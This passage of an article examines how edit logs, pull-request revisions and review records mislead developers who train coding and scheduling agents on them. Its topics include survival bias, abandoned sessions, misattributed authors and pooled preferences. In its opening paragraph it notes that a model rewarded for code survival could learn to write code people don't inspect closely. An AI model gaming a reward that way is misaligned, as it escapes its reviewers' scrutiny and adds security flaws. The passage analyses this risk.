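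Whether an agent's code survives is also an ambiguous signal. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its lines survived, compared with 55.9% when the developer wrote more of the code. Commits from the first group also introduced about three times as many security flaws per line. A model trained to maximize survival could learn to write code that people don't inspect closely.

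### Edits with unrelated causes

Some edits have nothing to do with the quality of the proposal. In one pull request that Watanabe and colleagues examined, the only change needed was to update the version number from `3.0.0-alpha01` to `3.0.0-alpha02` for a new release. A model that imitates this edit learns a number that will soon be out of date. If it is instead trained to prefer the edited version to the original, it learns that the newer number is better, even in projects that have no such release.

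A developer can remove some of these edits by keeping only revisions that respond to a comment, as Meta did. This also removes every edit made without a comment, including those that express a real preference. Sorting edits by purpose is also difficult. When two of Watanabe's colleagues labeled the revisions independently, they agreed on only 64.1% of the labels.

### Edits that never reach the log

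People sometimes give up on an agent and do the work elsewhere. If the log then contains nothing, a worse agent can look better. Suppose two agents each make 100 proposals:

| What happens | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts the proposal unchanged | 60 | 60 |
| The user makes a small fix, with a cost of 0.1 | 30 | 10 |
| The user gives up, with a cost of 1 that nobody records | 10 | 30 |
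| Average cost in the log | 0.033 | 0.014 |
| True average cost | 0.13 | 0.31 |

Agent B causes more than twice as much extra work as agent A, but less than half as much work is logged for it. A company that chose between them by logged edits would pick agent B, the worse one.

SWE-chat has no record of a session if the user abandons everything the agent produced. A model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero, the true average would be 65.9.

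An abandoned pull request leaves a record, but usually not the reason it was abandoned. Of the rejected pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues studied, 64.1% had no explanation. Sohail and colleagues found that developers sometimes assigned the same task to Copilot several times and got a separate pull request each time, so an unmerged attempt may have been useful for comparing options.

Logs can also show accepted work as rejected. Programmers at Meta often copied the proposed code into their own editor instead of clicking "accept". Maddila and colleagues looked for the same text on the same lines of the final version, but this misses code that a programmer moved or changed slightly. An agent that schedules meetings could have a similar problem. If the manager rejects the agent's proposal and creates the event by hand, the developer would have to compare the proposal with the calendar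 to find the edit.

### Several authors and one set of house rules

A log may also list the wrong author for an edit. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agents wrote 72.5% of the review comments on agents' pull requests. About a quarter of the comments that people wrote were commands to an agent. Watanabe and colleagues found that Claude had helped write the revisions in 41.1% of the revised pull requests. A developer who treats all these comments and revisions as human corrections would train the model partly on its own preferences or another model's.

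People's standards also differ. If one reviewer asks for a comment above every function and another deletes such comments, a model trained on their combined log will be influenced more by the one who handles more pull requests. It can learn both preferences only if the training data identifies the reviewer or gives it some other way to tell the situations apart.

Meta's model gives a clear example of a house rule. GPT-4o answered one comment with working code that used an older function from the PHP language. The trained models used a newer function from Hack, the related language that Meta's programmers use. This was an improvement inside Meta, but a project written in ordinary PHP couldn't run the new code.

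Testing the model on more edits from the same company won't reveal the problem, because following the house rule counts as correct there too. Testing whether the code runs may not reveal it either, since code in two different styles may pass. A developer who wants a generally better model should keep some whole projects out of the training data and test on those.

### Pooled edits

Training on everyone's edits together can spread one person's preference to people who don't share it. Suppose ten managers each review thirty interviews that an agent has proposed for 09:00. Nine like early interviews and approve all thirty. The tenth moves all thirty to 10:30. The log doesn't record which manager reviewed which interview.

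The preference loss uses only the 30 edits, not the 270 approvals, and every edit favors 10:30. With enough training on these edits, the model will propose 10:30 to all ten managers. Under imitation, nine tenths of the training targets start at 09:00, so a model that always proposes the most likely time will keep offering 09:00 to the one manager who changes it to 10:30.

Recording the manager's name in the context would let the model learn both preferences, but it wouldn't help an eleventh manager who isn't in the training data. That manager would probably get whichever behavior was more common in training, with no sign that it came from other managers' edits. A developer could train one model for each group, then use the method for choosing among models during use to pick one based on the new manager's edits. This might help, but Misra and colleagues didn't test it.

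### What separate models would cost

Computing time is probably not the main obstacle to training a model for each project. In *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, training a model with 7 billion parameters on review records took 113 hours on four graphics processors. A single project has much less data. If training time falls in proportion, a project with 500 reviews would need about 20 minutes.

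The shortage of data is harder to overcome. A model trained on Meta's smaller set of 2,900 carefully checked pairs scored only four percentage points higher than GPT-4o on the matching test. A typical project will have fewer pairs, and a single manager will have fewer still. The developer would also have to store and test every model, and repeat the training whenever a better base model came out. A full copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes, so a thousand would take about 14 terabytes. Training a small set of extra weights for each project and sharing the rest would reduce the storage but not the testing.

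Many developers write their project's conventions in a text file instead. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes files that cover project organization, commands to run and conventions to follow, and that the software automatically adds to a coding agent's prompt. When a developer objects that some code breaks a convention, the agent can add the rule to the file. Watanabe and colleagues recommend such files because so many revisions concerned style and structure. Agents don't always follow written rules, as the TellOnce experiments showed, but a team can correct a wrong rule in a minute without affecting any other team.
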